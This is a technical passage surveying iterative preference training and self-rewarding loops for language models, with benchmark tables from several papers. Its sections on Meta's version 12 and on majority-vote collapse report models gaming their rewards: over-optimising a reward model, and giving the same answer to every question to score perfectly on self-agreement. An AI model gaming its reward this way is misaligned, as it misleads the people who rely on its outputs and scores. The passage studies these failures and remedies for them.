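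Fresh prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on real users, the model trained on the newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much people use the chat once they start.

Collecting new labels doesn't preserve abilities that annotators aren't comparing. By the seventh version, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size, and accuracy on short Python programs was 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The labels were also noisy. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against single annotators' verdicts, training appeared to make almost no difference, but on pairs where three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%.

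Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which over-optimised despite the retraining. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and version 12 had begun to overuse emojis.

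Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. Three versions are too few to show that 65% is the right limit, and engagement is only a proxy for what users value.

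## What changes when answers can be checked or put to a vote

A program can check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known solution, but not whether a chat reply is engaging. A training loop that uses this check never rewards a wrong final answer, yet its gains still shrink from round to round. When nobody knows the solutions, the loop can treat the model's most common answer as correct. That works almost as well at first, but after long training the model may give the same wrong answer to every question.

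### Correct solutions against incorrect ones

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and these were used to form up to ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The paper ran the same loop on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The problems stayed the same in every round.

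| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

On GSM8K, successive rounds of training improved accuracy by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, and the last gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.1. The gains also shrank on MATH, even though the model still failed four-fifths of the test problems.

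A second round of training helped more than doubling the data. Two ordinary rounds reached 78.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.8% for one round with twice as many preference pairs.

The check covers only the final answer. A guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some of the chosen ARC solutions probably contained bad reasoning, but accuracy still rose.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

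Pang and colleagues added a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

The new term is the average log-probability per token of the chosen solution, with α = 1. It matters because training can lower the DPO loss by making both solutions less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose the log-probability drops by 10 for the chosen solution and by 30 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the correct solution is now about 22,000 times less likely.

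In the GSM8K runs, DPO without the extra term made the chosen solutions less likely, and accuracy after one round was 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the term. On MATH, DPO without the term left accuracy at 12.4%, no better than before training.

The extra term isn't enough by itself either. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2% on GSM8K, but it also made the incorrect solutions more likely, presumably because correct and incorrect solutions share much of their text. Only the combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

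### Why the gains shrink under a correct check

A problem yields a preference pair only if the model gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model stopped making mistakes on many questions. Pang and colleagues sampled more randomly in later rounds to get more wrong answers. Even so, if the model solves a problem 98% of the time, there is more than a 50% chance that 30 attempts will include no wrong answer.

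Under exact updates, the rate of improvement equals the variance of the scores. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but less than 0.05 when *p* is 5% or 95%. Progress on MATH can therefore stall at a low accuracy if most of the remaining problems are ones the model almost never solves.

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, tested how problem difficulty affects training by sampling 100 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Training only on problems the model solved more than 87.5% of the time, or only on those it solved less than 12.5% of the time, gave much worse results than training on all of them. Training only on the problems in between did slightly better than using them all. Their method samples three trial answers to each problem, then uses the rest of the sampling budget on problems that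 seem to be in the middle range. Over three rounds, it beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three of the models they tested.

### A reward model that improves alongside the policy

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can show where the solution went wrong, which a known answer can't. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained one together with Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 labelled the steps in Qwen's latest solutions, and the reward model trained on those labels. They then used its scores to choose the pairs for DPO, giving each solution the score of its weakest step.

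The first two rows below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The last row is the reward model's score, out of 100, at finding faulty steps.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 56.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Majority of 64 answers | 66.3% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Reward model | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

Both models improved, but less broadly than the averages suggest. Most of the policy's gain in round 3 came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. On the other three, the average gains were 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points. The reward model improved by 17 points on solutions to GSM8K problems and by 8 on MATH, but hardly at all on two sets of olympiad-level problems. DeepSeek-V3 supplied new labels in every round, so the judge was retrained with outside help rather than by self-judging.

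Tu and colleagues also ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using only known answers to form the pairs. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, about the same as the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning on similar data. Performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds, so they sampled more randomly in later rounds to get further gains. The starting model mattered a great deal, since in the single-round tests the best recipe added 7.3 points to Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.1 to Llama-3.1-8B.

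### Training on a majority vote

A model's most common answer to a problem is often right, because its correct solutions all reach the same answer while its mistakes tend to scatter across many. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training loop on this idea in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained for chat.

1. A chat-trained version of the same model writes extra problems in the style of the existing ones.
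2. The current model writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer.
3. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one. Problems drop out if the top answer gets less than half the votes, or less than 60% to 70% in the second round.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the loss that Pang and colleagues used, multiplied by a weight.

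If *V* is the number of votes for a solution's answer and *k* the number of solutions, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

A pair whose two answers got six votes and one vote has a weight of 0.625, and a pair whose answers got four and one has a weight of 0.375. Without the weights, accuracy on GSM8K was 2.5 points lower after the first round and 1.3 points lower after the second.

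The table compares this loop with the same training on known answers. The rows marked "majority of 8" give the vote-trained model's results using its most common answer out of eight.

| Benchmark and training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, known answers | 41.2% | 61.4% | 64.3% | – |
| GSM8K, votes | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K, votes, majority of 8 | 51.8% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
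| MATH, known answers | 14.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | – |
| MATH, votes | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| MATH, votes, majority of 8 | 18.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 24.7% |

(Another table in the paper gives the starting majority score on GSM8K as 58.8%.)

On GSM8K, training with known answers raised accuracy by 20.2 points in the first round and 2.9 in the second, while training with votes raised it by 19.9 and 2.9. Gains slowed just as sharply with known answers, so wrong votes can't be the main reason for the slowdown. Votes also did far better than the reward model ArmoRM, which led to only 50.1% accuracy after two rounds.

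Voting depends on having enough problems with a clear winner. On MATH, only about a quarter of the original training problems had one. Requiring an answer to win 70% of the votes in the first round gave more accurate pairs but left fewer than 700 of them, and the model's accuracy barely rose above its starting value.

### Why the votes become more uniform

The share of votes going to the top answer rose in every round. Prasad and colleagues suggest three reasons: the model becomes more accurate, preference training reduces the variety of its answers, and training on votes teaches it to give in one attempt the answer it used to reach by majority vote.

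Voting provides less training signal as the votes converge. On GSM8K, the majority answer was 10.5 points more accurate than a single answer after round 1, 7.2 points after round 2 and 6.6 after round 3. This difference is the generation–verification gap, with the vote as the verifier. It narrowed because single answers became more accurate while the majority answer didn't improve after the first round.

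Finding a rejected answer also becomes harder when all eight solutions agree, so Prasad and colleagues had to sample eight more at a higher temperature.

### When the majority is wrong

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* has the same weakness.

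Training a model to match majority votes can make it better on questions where the majority is right and worse on the rest, but long training can do more damage than that. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. The model gave 32 answers to each problem and was rewarded for those that matched the majority. They took a new vote at every step, using the current model.

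When the model trained on rewards it gave itself, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first rose as fast as it did with training on known answers, and roughly doubled at its peak. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training on known answers kept producing slow gains. Just as accuracy began to fall, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

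A model can maximise this reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its repeated answers to each question then always agree. Its proxy score is perfect, but its true score is close to zero because it hasn't solved anything.

Other models collapse too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence in long training runs. The only stable combination was majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on MATH problems. With the confidence reward, the same model collapsed after about 200 steps.

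### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the right moment. They used 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems.
- **Fixing the votes.** They took all the votes once, from the original model, and trained on those. Training stayed stable and performed about as well as with constantly updated votes.
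- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented a collapse over three passes through the data. Choosing the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself worked, so this remedy doesn't need known answers.

Fixed votes work for the same reason as the frozen judge in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. If the policy starts giving the same answer to every question, the labels don't change to match it, so the reward drops.

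Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, looked for labels that could still improve during training. In one version, a larger model rephrases each problem, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. In another, the label is the majority answer from a "teacher" model, whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The teacher moves about 1% of the way toward the policy at each step early in training, and about 0.01% by the end. A third version combines the two.

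The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. Each score has a standard error of about two points.

| Training signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Known answers | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Rephrased problems | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
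| Both | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |

Accuracy on a separate validation set collapsed when models were trained on plain majority votes. The scores in the table don't show this, presumably because they come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. One vote-trained model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

Rephrasing prevented the collapse on MATH but not on DAPO, which is unsurprising because a model that answers 0 to every problem also answers 0 to every rephrased one. The slow teacher remained stable on both datasets and did better than a teacher that never changed, which reached 78.0% with Qwen3-8B and 45.0% with Llama. Updating the labels therefore helped in these runs, as long as it happened slowly.

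With the two Qwen models, training with known answers still beat every version by at least four points. The paper also reports cases where its methods did better than known answers, such as 94.0% against 87.2% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B. But that model started at 27.8% on GSM8K while solving 72.4% of the much harder MATH problems, so most of its apparent progress on GSM8K was probably learning to present answers in the expected format.

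*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when voting is safe as unsettled. It cites evidence that some gains from training without labels come from spurious rewards or from test problems that had leaked into the training data.

### Judging one step at a time

A model can also judge its own reasoning one step at a time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a single grade for a long solution is too crude. In their test, GPT-4o agreed with people on 88% of comparisons between two steps, but only 32% of the time when grading whole solutions. Part of this gap is due to chance, because a random choice between two steps would agree with people about half the time, while a random grade on a longer scale would match theirs much less often.

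Their loop starts with Qwen2.5-Math models, fine-tuned on worked solutions and on about 4,200 examples of how to compare steps.

1. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them two at a time.
2. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. If all six tie, the procedure goes back a step.
3. The solution continues from the chosen step until it is complete.
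4. DPO trains the model on the pairs of steps, each in the context of the steps before it.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with ordinary self-judging of whole answers.

| Model and judging | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
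| 72B, whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Judging steps did better than judging whole answers at both model sizes, but two of the six benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. For the 72B model, eight extra correct answers on those two account for 3.8 of the 4.7 points gained. On the four larger benchmarks, judging steps added an average of 2.6 points to the 7B model and 1.3 to the 72B model, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for judging whole answers. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems, so the growing supply of data may have hidden some of the usual slowdown in gains.

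The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out comparisons barely changed, staying between 91.6% and 92.8% for the 7B model and between 95.2% and 95.8% for the 72B model. As in earlier tests of this kind, though, the steps being judged didn't come from the current policy.

On MATH, the 72B model's solutions fell from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58% longer, so total length hardly changed. A candidate step that gets further towards the answer may look better in a comparison, which would reward the model for putting more into each step. If the trend continued, a whole solution would eventually fit into a single step, and the method would be judging whole answers again.
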